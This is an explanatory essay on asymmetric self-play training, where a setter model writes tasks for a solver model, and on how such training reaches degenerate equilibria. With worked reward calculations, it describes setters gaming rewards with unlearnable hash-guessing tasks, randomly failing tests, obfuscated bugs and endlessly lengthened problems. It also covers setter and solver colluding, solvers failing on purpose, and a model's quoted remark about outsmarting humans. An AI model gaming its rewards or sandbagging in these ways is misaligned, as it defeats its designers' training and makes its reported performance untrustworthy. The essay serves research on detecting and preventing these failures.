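# Collusion and degenerate equilibria when one model sets tasks for another

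## How one model sets tasks for another, and what can go wrong

A language model, the solver, can learn by attempting tasks that another model, the setter, writes for it. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The checker may be a program run, a proof checker, a vote among attempts or a further model. Training then pushes the solver towards answers that the checker accepts and the setter towards tasks that score well on some measure of usefulness. This is usually called asymmetric self-play because the two models have different jobs, unlike the two sides of a chess program that plays against itself. The idea predates language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer.

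The designer wants a solver that improves at problems people care about, but no simple formula can measure how much a new task contributes to that. The setter's reward is therefore a proxy, usually some function of how often the solver succeeds, and training moves the setter towards whatever tasks score best on it, whether or not they help the solver improve.

### Why train a setter

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and a training step makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This requires many problems with checkable answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that assembling them may soon become unsustainable. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue that the shortage is now in good questions, because there are already substitutes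 for answer keys, such as treating the most common answer among many attempts as correct.

A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as training continues. GRPO, a widely used update rule, compares several attempts at the same problem and shifts the solver towards those that scored above the group's average. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, they all score the same and the solver doesn't change. It therefore learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts and not others. As it improves, it starts to solve the easy problems every time, and it may never solve the hardest ones.

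In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a solver on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks proofs. With plain reinforcement learning, the solver never proved 1,346 of them. In a self-play run, where a setter wrote easier theorems related to the unsolved ones, the solver proved almost 10% of those 1,346. This comparison somewhat overstates the setter's benefit, because the 1,346 theorems are by definition the ones the plain run failed to prove, and the self-play run made about twice as many attempts.

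Using a frozen setter, a model that is prompted for new tasks but never trained, takes less compute. Bailey and colleagues also tried this, and the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen setter produced. In the shorter runs of Zhao and colleagues, training the setter raised the average benchmark score only from 45.4 to 46.8. The case for training the setter is therefore strongest in long runs, which also give it the most time to go wrong.

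### One round of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, built by Zhao and colleagues, is a good running example because it has few parts. One language model both sets and solves the tasks, using different prompts, and a Python interpreter checks its work. Training starts from one trivial program, a function that returns its input. The system uses three types of task: predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of its behaviour. A round of output prediction goes as follows.

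1. The model reads six earlier tasks from its own store, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input. One program that the paper prints finds the longest stretch of a list that holds at most *k* distinct values. Its input is the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 with *k* = 2.
2. Python runs the program, and the result, 4, becomes the answer key. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden module or returns different results on two runs.
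3. The same model, now in the solver's role, sees the program and the input and reasons its way to an output. The system samples eight attempts to estimate the solve rate *s*, the share that the checker marks correct. Suppose three of the eight answer 4, so that *s* = 3/8.
4. A correct answer earns the solver 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The setter earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 1 − *s* otherwise, here 5/8.
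5. One reinforcement learning step updates the shared weights from both sets of rewards, comparing each reward with the average for its own role and task type.

Every valid task enters the store, whatever reward it earned, and may serve as an example in later prompts. A poor task can therefore influence the setter long after the round that produced it. Even so, the loop raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 without any human-written problems.

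Papers use many names for the setter and the solver. Zhao and colleagues call the setter the "proposer", as do Chen and colleagues. Bailey and colleagues call it the "Conjecturer". Two papers on models that handle images as well as text, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) and *DUEL* (2026), use "challenger". Papers on simulated worlds use "teacher" and "student", "adversary" and "protagonist", and, in one well-known case, "Alice" and "Bob". In theorem proving, the solver is often called the "prover".

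### The game between them

Each model's reward depends on what the other does, so the loop is a game in the technical sense, and a few terms from game theory help predict where it ends up. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains how these terms correspond to those of reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The setter's policy gives the probability of each program it might write next, and the solver's policy gives the probability of each possible answer. A best response is a policy that earns the most reward while the other player's policy stays fixed. If the setter writes only sorting puzzles, the solver's best response is to solve them perfectly, and it earns no extra reward for being good at anything else.

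A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. When the setter plays φ and the solver plays θ, their average rewards are A(φ, θ) and B(φ, θ) respectively. The pair (φ\*, θ\*) is an equilibrium when A(φ\*, θ\*) ≥ A(φ, θ\*) and B(φ\*, θ\*) ≥ B(φ\*, θ) for all alternatives φ and θ. For example, the pair is at an equilibrium if the setter writes only sorting puzzles, the solver solves them perfectly, and no other kind of task would give the setter a higher average reward.

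The definition requires only that neither side could gain by changing alone. It doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good, that there is only one equilibrium or that training will reach it. Garrido-Merchán calls Nash equilibrium a good consistency condition but a bad convergence target. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is bad for both players. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both earn 1 when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

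What can go wrong depends largely on how the setter's reward relates to the solver's. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the setter gains a point and the solver loses one for every failed attempt, the setter does best by writing tasks that nobody can solve. *DUEL* treats its game as zero-sum. At equilibrium, the challenger's true and false claims minimise the solver's expected reward, subject to an extra term that restrains the challenger. In a common-interest game, both players receive the same reward. If each earns a point for every correct answer, the setter does best by writing trivial tasks, such as 1 + 1. The Absolute Zero Reasoner lies between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role's reward rose, the other's often fell, but the setter also did poorly when tasks were unsolvable, so the two roles were only mildly opposed.

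The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses its best response. The setter is the leader if it fixes a distribution of tasks, the solver trains on them until it stops improving, and the setter's reward depends on the resulting solver. Garrido-Merchán classifies curriculum design as this kind of game and notes that updating both players at the same rate makes a different game with a different solution. Working systems often fit neither description. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains the two models in turns and holds the solver fixed while scoring each new task from eight attempts. The setter's reward therefore reflects the solver's current ability, whereas a Stackelberg leader's reward would reflect what the solver went on to learn.

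### Four kinds of bad task

Some tasks are too easy to teach a model anything, such as asking one that can read code what *f* returns for 7 when *f* returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found a less obvious version of this problem when they required new programs to build on earlier ones, hoping the tasks would get harder over time. The setter often wrote a wrapper that returned the old program's output unchanged, so the task looked composite but was no harder than before, and the team abandoned the approach.

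A task can be impossible. Python can compute the SHA-256 digest of the word *cat* at once, but SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that no present solver will work out the digest without running code. The Absolute Zero Reasoner forbids Python's hashing module. In theorem proving, an impossible task is typically a false statement. Bailey and colleagues drew 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean and removed about a third, leaving 3,323, because another model judged them unprovable due to translation errors. Those errors arose even though no setter was trying to score points.

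A task can be wrongly marked. The question "What text does Python print for the set *red*, *green*, *blue*?" has no single answer, because the order can change from one run to the next. A solver that gives one valid order fails if the answer key recorded another. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the filter that kept programs with this kind of problem out of training. The setter began to write programs whose output depended on such ordering, on how Python displays decimal fractions, or on side effects. Marking by vote can also go wrong. If five of eight attempts make the same mistake in a multiplication, their wrong result becomes the answer key.

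Finally, a task can be valid but useless. "Prove that for every real *x*, either *x*² + 1 > 0, or *x*⁷ = 3, or *x* < −40" is true and checkable, but the solver only has to notice that the first clause is always true. Bailey and colleagues found that setters converged on this pattern when reward depended only on the solve rate. Over 80% of the setter's problems came to have conclusions built from "or" clauses, compared with less than 10% of the theorems the researchers wanted solved, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. This setter supplied more solvable problems than a better-supervised one did, yet its solver proved fewer of the target theorems. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that a different reward also led to useless tasks. Its setter saw a known theorem and earned reward for new ones that affected the solver's training in a similar way. By the 75th iteration, 96%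 of the eligible output consisted of near-copies, many with only the names changed.

The solve rate helps identify only some of these bad tasks. A rate of 1 shows that a task is too easy, and a rate of 0 suggests that it is impossible, although a solver that succeeds one time in ten will still fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time. Wrongly marked and useless tasks can have any rate in between, which is the range where the task-setting model earns a reward based on the solve rate.

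### Collusion, degenerate equilibrium and drift

Collusion is joint behavior that raises both players' rewards at the expense of the designer's goal. In one experiment with this structure, Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver for agreeing with its own other attempts, and the setter by one minus the solver's true accuracy. A solver that always gives the same wrong answer therefore earns full reward, and so does the setter, because its tasks appear as hard as possible. In the runs without a filter, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly while getting nearly every answer wrong.

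A degenerate equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player gains by changing alone, but the solver no longer learns what the designer wanted. Neither player has to benefit from it. In the zero-sum game above, a setter that writes only SHA-256 questions holds the solver at its worst possible reward, and the solver has no available policy that would do better. Collusion and a degenerate equilibrium can also occur together. The solver that is always wrong and always in agreement is at an equilibrium with its setter, because both already earn the maximum reward.

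Training can also drift into failure without either model benefiting. In one run by Bailey and colleagues, the solver's update rule made its attempts at any given problem almost identical, so solve rates piled up at 0 and 1. The setter gets no reward at those rates, and it stopped learning. With a different update rule for the solver and the same reward for the setter, solve rates stayed spread out and the setter kept improving. A designer who mistook this failure for collusion would have changed the rewards and left the cause, the solver's update rule, in place.

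None of these failures requires a model to intend anything. Garrido-Merchán compares reward hacking to a contractor who maximises the payout of a badly written contract, and Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw to the update taking the easiest direction, which was towards agreement on any answer at all. One incident could suggest intent. While planning a task, a Llama model in training as an Absolute Zero Reasoner wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues reasonably flagged this as a safety concern, but the model had been prompted to write a program whose output is hard to predict, and a single sample is weak evidence of a plan. A clearer sign of collusion would be setter and solver rewards that both stay high while the solver's accuracy on outside problems stalls or falls.

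## Working out the bad outcomes before training starts

A designer can find many of a training game's bad equilibria on paper before training starts. The designer first lists the kinds of task that the setter could write and that would pass the checks, including kinds nobody wants. For each kind, the designer works out the solver's best response and how often the solver would succeed after training only on that kind. The designer then calculates the setter's average reward against that trained solver and checks whether another kind of task would earn more. If none would, and the solver has nothing useful left to learn, the pair is at a degenerate equilibrium.

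The solver's current success rate can't replace the middle step, because it may change with training. A task that the solver gets right half the time today may be one it always gets right after more training, and the setter's reward for that task will change accordingly. But if the solver can't learn a task, its success rate on that task stays the same indefinitely, and so does the setter's reward.

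Four tasks are enough to expose most faults in a reward. In the easy task, the solver predicts the output of a program that returns its input unchanged, and it always gets this right. The learnable task is an ordinary programming puzzle that the solver currently gets right half the time. In the impossible task, the solver must give the 256-bit SHA-256 digest of a word. In the guessing task, it must give only the last two bits of that digest. There are four possible answers and the solver can't tell which is right, so it succeeds a quarter of the time by luck and doesn't improve with practice.

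### What each reward favours

The table gives the setter's average reward for each task when the system attempts it eight times. As before, *s* is the solve rate.

| Setter's reward | Easy | Learnable | Impossible | Four-way guess | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Easy |
| 1 − *s* | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| 1 − *s*, but 0 when *s* is 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 | Guess |
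| *s*(1 − *s*) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.16 | Learnable, tied with a two-way guess |
| Regret, compared with a perfect solver | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| Regret, compared with the best solver that training could produce | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Learnable |
| Measured learning progress | 0 | Above 0 | 0 | 0 on average | Learnable |

Zhao and colleagues chose the reward in the third row for the Absolute Zero Reasoner. It rules out trivial and impossible tasks but still gives the highest reward to the guess.

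The product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when the solver succeeds half the time, so it favours the learnable puzzle over the four-way guess. But the setter can ask for one bit of the digest instead of two. The solver can only guess that bit, so it succeeds half the time. The question therefore earns the same reward as the puzzle, and keeps earning it after the solver has mastered the puzzle. Any reward that depends only on the solve rate has this weakness. A question with *m* equally likely answers has a solve rate of 1/*m*, so the setter can choose *m* to get close to whichever solve rate, up to a half, earns the most.

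Regret is how much better the best possible solver would do than the current one, so it depends on which solvers count as possible. If a perfect solver counts, the full-digest question gets the highest reward, because that solver could compute SHA-256 unaided. If only solvers that training could produce count, both digest questions get no reward. But nobody knows in advance how good training could make the solver, so systems that reward regret have to estimate regret.

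Learning progress is the solve rate after training on a task minus the rate before. It is the only reward in the table that measures what the designer cares about, but it is noisy. If the solver makes eight attempts before training and eight after, and any fall counts as zero, a four-option question answered by guessing yields an average reward of about 0.08 from chance alone. That could easily exceed the solver's improvement on a real problem after one training step.

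### A guess that earns almost the maximum

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward is worth working through in full, because it looks safe. Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. On average, a share 1 − *p* of the eight attempts fails, and the setter earns that share, with one exception. When all eight fail, the share is 1 but the setter gets 0. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. When all eight succeed, the share is already 0, so there is nothing to correct. The setter's average reward is therefore

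R(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸.

The reward peaks where its slope is zero, which requires 8(1 − *p*)⁷ = 1. That gives 1 − *p* ≈ 0.743, so the best solve rate is about 0.26 and the maximum reward is about 0.650. A problem that the solver gets right half the time earns 0.496. The four-way guess has *p* = 0.25 and earns 0.75 − 0.75⁸, about 0.0002 less than the maximum.

Making more attempts per task doesn't remove the problem. With 16 attempts, the maximum reward rises to 0.779, at a lower solve rate of about 0.17. A task that requires a six-way guess, such as the remainder when the digest is divided by six, also earns 0.779.

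The guess also passes the system's checks, because the program gives the same result on both runs. The ban on Python's hashing module blocks the shortest version, but the setter can write its own scrambling code. A program could square its input, add a constant, take the remainder on division by a large prime, repeat this 500 times and return the final remainder modulo four. Python runs this instantly, but the solver has to answer within 8,096 tokens (roughly, word fragments), too few to carry out the steps one by one. The program imports nothing, so a list of forbidden modules can't exclude it.

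The solver gets 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, so guessing among four options earns it −0.125 on average. The average is the same whichever option it picks, so it can't gain by changing its answer. The setter could gain at most 0.0002 by writing something else. The pair is therefore at an equilibrium for all practical purposes, and the solver learns nothing.

This equilibrium depends on the solver varying its guesses. If the solver always answers 00, its eight attempts at any one task are all right or all wrong, and the setter gets no reward. The solver does equally well either way, so its own reward doesn't favor varied guesses over repeated ones. Zhao and colleagues add a small training bonus for varied output, which would help keep the guesses varied. The equilibrium wouldn't hold with the solver described earlier whose attempts at each problem became almost identical.

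The calculation shows what the reward favors, but reinforcement learning only strengthens what the setter already writes occasionally. Scrambling arithmetic isn't unusual, though, and a setter prompted to write programs with hard-to-predict outputs may well produce some.

### Strategies in a software-repair game

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a game with a much larger space of possible tasks and then analysed how a setter could exploit it. A single 32-billion-parameter model explores a real code repository and inserts a bug as the setter, then tries to repair the bug as the solver.

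The setter submits five files: a patch that inserts the bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, a program that reads the test results, and a second patch that weakens the tests so they miss the bug. The solver sees the second patch in reverse, which shows what tests the repaired code must pass. Before the solver starts, the system checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code and that enough of them fail once the bug is inserted. It also restores each altered file separately and requires at least one failing test to pass again, which shows that every altered file contributes to the bug.

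The solver gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The setter gets −1 if its bug fails the checks, −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it, and 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise, where *s* is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed. For valid bugs, this is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so the best solve rate for the setter with eight attempts is again about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2.

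They then argue that a sufficiently intelligent setter could choose a dominant strategy, one that earns it the maximum reward whatever the solver does. If the setter controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with exactly the probability that maximizes its reward. The solver's work then has no effect on its own score, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

Obvious fixes to the rules don't help much. If the designer requires tests to give the same result every time, the setter can derive a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different solutions still pass or fail unpredictably. Like the four-way guess, this works only if the solver's attempts differ. If the designer requires the original code to pass, the setter can write the test to make an exception for that code.

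Wei and colleagues' system restores the original test files before marking a repair, which blocks the simplest version. The setter still has some influence over the marking because it writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results. Even without that influence, it could add a function that fails at random to the repository, then obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the change. Since the solver has no reason to break more code, its best response is to do nothing. Wei and colleagues doubt that designers can rule this out in principle while the setter can write arbitrary programs.

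A setter with less freedom can use a strategy called tunnel vision, in which it finds one adjustable source of difficulty and ignores everything else. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the setter can lengthen the numbers until the solve rate is ideal, then lengthen them again whenever the solver improves. It can also chain problems together. A task made of six separate problems, each of which the solver gets right 80% of the time, has a solve rate of 0.8⁶, or 26%. When the solver reaches 90% on each problem, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to 25%. The setter keeps earning almost the maximum reward without introducing a new kind of problem. The solver learns something at first, but progress stops when it reaches the limit of what it can do on that kind of task.

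Tunnel vision seems more likely than random tests or obfuscation in present systems. Those two require the setter to find a scheme that looks deliberate, and Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent setter might not design one if it were unaware of its own situation. The setter can reach tunnel vision without that insight by making the numbers longer, since each small step towards the ideal solve rate earns more reward.

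They propose three mitigations. The setter should draw on large and varied real data, such as many code repositories, so that its tasks resemble real ones. The setter also shouldn't move far from the behaviour its initial instructions produce, and training should stop before it reaches tunnel vision, though it can still learn to pass the validity checks and judge difficulty roughly. Designers shouldn't rely on self-play to improve a model's use of human language, because two models training together could settle on habits that suit each other but not people. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The optimal reply is to accept any positive amount, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair.

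These measures limit how far training optimizes the setter's reward, but they don't change the reward. Using real repositories doesn't rule out the obfuscation strategy either, since that strategy starts from a real repository. Stopping early also gives up long runs, where the case for training a setter is strongest.

### How much the solve rate helped

The game worked for as long as Wei and colleagues ran it. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a comparison model that trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests from human-curated data. Wei and colleagues then ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time to see what mattered.

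Training in both roles gave the best results. A model trained only to insert bugs got worse at fixing them. A model trained only to repair bugs from earlier self-play runs also did worse than the full system. Wei and colleagues attribute this to its fixed set of bugs, but the model also missed the practice in exploring repositories and running tests that comes with inserting bugs, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

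The setter's instructions also affected how much the solver improved. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the setter made superficial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. The solver improved more when the prompt told the setter to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when those removals were mixed with bugs that undid changes from the repository's history.

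The most informative ablation for a reward designer removed the solve rate from the setter's reward, leaving 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that failed. Wei and colleagues found that including the solve rate gave only a slight, largely negligible advantage. They suggest that the setter can learn little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug easy or hard, and that solvers can tolerate a mixture of difficulties, since tasks that are too easy or too hard waste computation but do no harm.

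The reward formula supports the first explanation. With eight attempts, a task with a true solve rate between 0.15 and 0.4 earns, on average, within about 0.07 of the maximum on the Absolute Zero scale. Luck in the eight attempts typically moves the reward for a single task with a solve rate of 0.25 by about 0.25 in either direction. The setter therefore needs many similar tasks to distinguish a good one from a slightly better one.

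Leaving out the solve rate is attractive if it adds so little. A setter that earns the same reward for every valid bug has no incentive to rig tests or lengthen chains to reach a 26% success rate. It is instead rewarded for writing whatever passes the checks most reliably, which may be the same simple bug over and over. In this system, the prompt and the minimum numbers of altered files and failing tests guard against that. A sensible default is to reward validity alone at first and add the solve rate only if it produces a measurable gain.

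The evidence for that default comes from 150-step training runs of one system. The evaluations were also noisy, and Wei and colleagues report a standard error of about 2% for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Their setter changed during training even without the solve rate, because it shares its weights with the solver. A setter with separate weights might run out of new tasks sooner, as the frozen setter in the theorem-proving experiments did.

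### Failing on purpose

Like the setter, the solver might exploit the rules. A setter that aims for a fixed solve rate writes harder tasks as the solver improves, so the solver could keep its tasks easy by failing deliberately.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. In a centrally planned economy, a factory that exceeds its target this year can expect a higher target next year, so its managers hold back. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed the case where the planner can't commit to how it will revise the incentive scheme. Their model, set out in full in an earlier version (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983), has two periods and a firm that alone knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner offers a fixed payment plus a bonus for each unit of output, observes what the firm produces and then chooses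 new terms for the second period.

A productive firm makes more profit when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, because the planner then sets a more generous bonus. The firm therefore has a reason to hide its productivity by producing less in the first period. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer a first-period bonus that would be too generous if there were only one period.

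The planner and the firm closely resemble the setter and the solver in self-play, and the revised terms correspond to the next round of tasks. One difference is that the firm's productivity is constant, whereas the solver's ability is supposed to grow. A solver that fails on purpose may therefore also lose the training that would have improved it.

The firm holds back only because it cares about the second period. Freixas and colleagues represent this with a discount factor δ, the weight that the firm gives to second-period profit. The same trade-off could arise for a solver that gives weight δ to its second-round score. Suppose that if it does its best, it gets half of the first-round tasks right, and the setter then writes tasks that it gets right a quarter of the time. If it fails every first-round task, the setter switches to tasks that it always gets right. Honest effort is worth 0.5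 + 0.25δ and deliberate failure is worth δ, so failing is the better choice only if δ is greater than two-thirds.

In the usual training loop, δ is zero. A failed attempt gets no credit for the easier tasks that follow it, so the update discourages deliberate failure even when it would increase total reward over several rounds.

Experiments with simpler learners show how a change in the training method can bring the incentive back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes tests in which a learner could do well either by solving its task or by making its future inputs easier. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the current error but makes the other number less variable, and so easier to predict, in the next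 round. In another, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self and should consider only the current reward.

Ordinary learning algorithms generally behaved as intended and ignored the future benefit. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make their own future easier scored higher and were copied more often. The reward for each step stayed the same, but selection now favoured behaviour whose benefit came several steps later. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of actions, also failed sometimes, even when the designers had set it to value only immediate reward.

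The danger in self-play is an outer loop that selects solvers by the reward they earn inside the game. For example, a team might keep the best-scoring of several runs or tune the learning rate to maximise the solver's in-game success. Either choice could favour a solver whose setter had drifted towards easy tasks. Selecting solvers by their accuracy on a fixed set of outside problems removes the advantage of easy tasks. Training that gives one reward for several rounds raises the same concern, because early failures could earn credit for later successes.

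Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. The equivalent in self-play would be to rotate several solvers among several setters. The economic model suggests committing to a schedule in advance instead. A solver can't make its future tasks easier if the designer has already fixed their difficulty, but the designer then gives up most of the benefit of a setter that adapts.

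### A game or a curriculum

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a set of conference slides, that game theory is the wrong framework for what people call language-model self-play, because this training isn't zero-sum, has no Nash equilibrium and is more like autonomous curriculum learning. On this view there is only one learner, and the setter is part of the system that produces its training data.

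They are right that the game isn't zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, every equilibrium has the same value, and an equilibrium strategy does at least that well against any opponent, so it is worth using more self-play to get closer to one. Wei and colleagues draw the same contrast, and conclude that in their own game designers shouldn't want enough self-play to explore the rules fully. When a game isn't zero-sum, some of its equilibria may be useless to the designer, which is a good reason to look for them before training.

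John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise, whether or not the game is zero-sum. A model that writes texts of limited length has a vast but finite number of actions, so the claim that there is no Nash equilibrium is too strong. A particular neural network may be unable to represent the equilibrium policy, and training may never reach it. But the four-way guess shows that such games can have stable outcomes, at least to within 0.0002.

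What the curriculum view adds is an account of why some tasks teach and others don't. The accompanying paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), separates the patterns in training data that a learner could pick up from the part that it can't predict. Formally, among all the models *P* that fit within the learner's size and computing time, take the one that minimises

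|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(X)],

where X is the data. The first term is the length of the model's own description and the second is the average cost of encoding the data with its help. Liu and colleagues treat the length of the best model as a measure of learnable information, and the remaining cost as what still looks random to this learner. Hash bits have a very short best model ("all four answers are equally likely") and a remaining cost of two bits per answer that never falls. For a larger learner or one with more time to think, some of what looked random may turn out to have structure.

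This measure distinguishes the guess from the learnable puzzle, which the solve rate can't do. It also explains tunnel vision. Liu and colleagues point out that a curriculum can appear to get harder while still drawing on structurally similar tasks, so they don't consider curriculum learning a sufficient account either.

The game-theoretic view is still necessary because a trained setter responds to incentives. A few hash puzzles in a fixed curriculum waste a little computation, but a setter that earns 0.65 for each hash puzzle and 0.50 for a good problem will tend to write more hash puzzles. A designer needs the curriculum view to decide which tasks are useful and the payoff table to predict which ones the setter will produce.

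Liu and colleagues also estimated learnable information in small experiments with the three task types of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They measured how much worse the learner predicted each piece of data on first seeing it than after training, then added up the differences. Tasks that asked for a program contained much more learnable information than those that asked for an input or an output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. Meanwhile, the solver's performance declined and the setter's problems collapsed into repeated patterns.

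The measure is new and few people have tested it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show whether the learnable patterns are useful. A setter that invented an elaborate private notation and trained the solver on its rules could score well on learnable information without helping the solver with any problem people care about.

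## Paying the setter by time, failure or regret in simulated worlds

Before language models set tasks for one another, researchers trained setters in simulated worlds, where a task might be a maze to cross or some blocks to rearrange. The simulator decided whether an attempt succeeded, so when training went wrong, the cause was usually the setter's reward or how the setter learned from it, rather than wrong marking.

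### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice, the setter, moves around, perhaps flipping a light switch or opening a door, and then stops. Bob, the solver, must either put everything back as it was or, after the simulator resets, reach the state in which Alice stopped. Since Alice sets a task by carrying it out, every task in the reset version has a solution. The other version needs a world where most actions are reversible.

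If Alice takes *a* steps and Bob takes *b*, then, up to a scaling constant, Alice earns max(0, *b* − *a*) and Bob earns −*b*. They share a limit of *L* steps, and when Bob fails, *b* is set to the number of steps Alice left, *L* − *a*. Alice therefore earns max(0, *L* − 2*a*) for a task Bob fails.

Suppose the limit is 80 steps. If Bob finishes a task as fast as Alice, Alice earns nothing. If Bob fails, Alice earns 20 for a task that took Alice 30 steps and 60 for one that took 10. Alice does best with the quickest task that Bob can't yet do, which will often be just beyond Bob's ability. Once Bob learns it, the reward disappears and Alice has to find another. In one run in a small grid world, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one object, and later two and three.

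Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argued that this game has only good equilibria, in which Bob knows the fastest route between every pair of states. Their argument assumes a simplified setting with a finite number of states, predictable moves and policies stored as lookup tables. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If Alice earned anything on some task, Bob would be taking longer than Alice and could gain by switching to the fastest route, so Alice must earn nothing. If Bob were slower than the fastest route on a task that Alice never sets, Alice could earn a reward by setting that task along the fastest route, so Bob must be as fast as possible on those tasks too.

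The argument assumes that Alice can switch at once to any task, however different from her current ones. Real training changes a policy in small steps, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then covers only tasks that Alice already sets some of the time. They can guarantee nothing when neural networks replace lookup tables. In their experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

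### How Alice gets stuck

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, had worse results when they tried Alice and Bob in a maze with continuous movement. They report that the method "fails to learn to reach the goal from more than 40% of start-states". This could mean that Bob learned to reach the goal from at most 40% of start-states, or that he failed from more than 40% of them.

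They traced the problem to two causes. Alice chose each movement from a bell curve centred on one value, so its policy tended to settle on one direction. Bob also sometimes improved faster than Alice. Once Bob could return from everywhere Alice went in less time than Alice took to get there, Alice's reward was always zero, so it had no signal to learn from.

To show this in isolation, Florensa and colleagues replaced Bob with a fixed rule that reaches the goal from anywhere within a certain radius and fails from anywhere outside it. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on one small spot just outside the circle, as intended. The researchers then widened the circle to include that spot. Alice's reward fell to zero, but Alice stayed where it was. This isn't an equilibrium, because Alice could still gain by walking further. Training stalls anyway because the small variations Alice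 tries all get no reward.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues rejected a similar criticism from another 2017 paper by some of the same researchers. They said the criticism assumed a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they considered unlikely in practice. Widening the circle is such a jump, but in the maze experiment Bob learned in the ordinary way and Alice still got stuck.

Florensa and colleagues' own method has no trained setter. It begins at the goal, makes random movements to find nearby starting points, and keeps those from which the solver succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. As the solver improves, the starting points spread farther from the goal.

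### Paying for failure alone

Four years later, in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used Alice and Bob to train a simulated robot arm. They no longer based Alice's reward on a comparison of times. Alice moves objects on a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. She earns 5 if Bob fails and 0 if he succeeds. She also earns 1 for a valid goal and loses 3 for leaving objects outside the permitted area.

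With this reward, Alice no longer has to finish faster than Bob to get a reward. But she now gets the same reward for a goal far too hard for Bob as for one he nearly reached, so the reward doesn't encourage her to set tasks that he is ready to learn. Plappert and colleagues compensated for this by training Bob to imitate Alice's movements on the goals he had failed to reach, so that he could learn from a task without having solved it.

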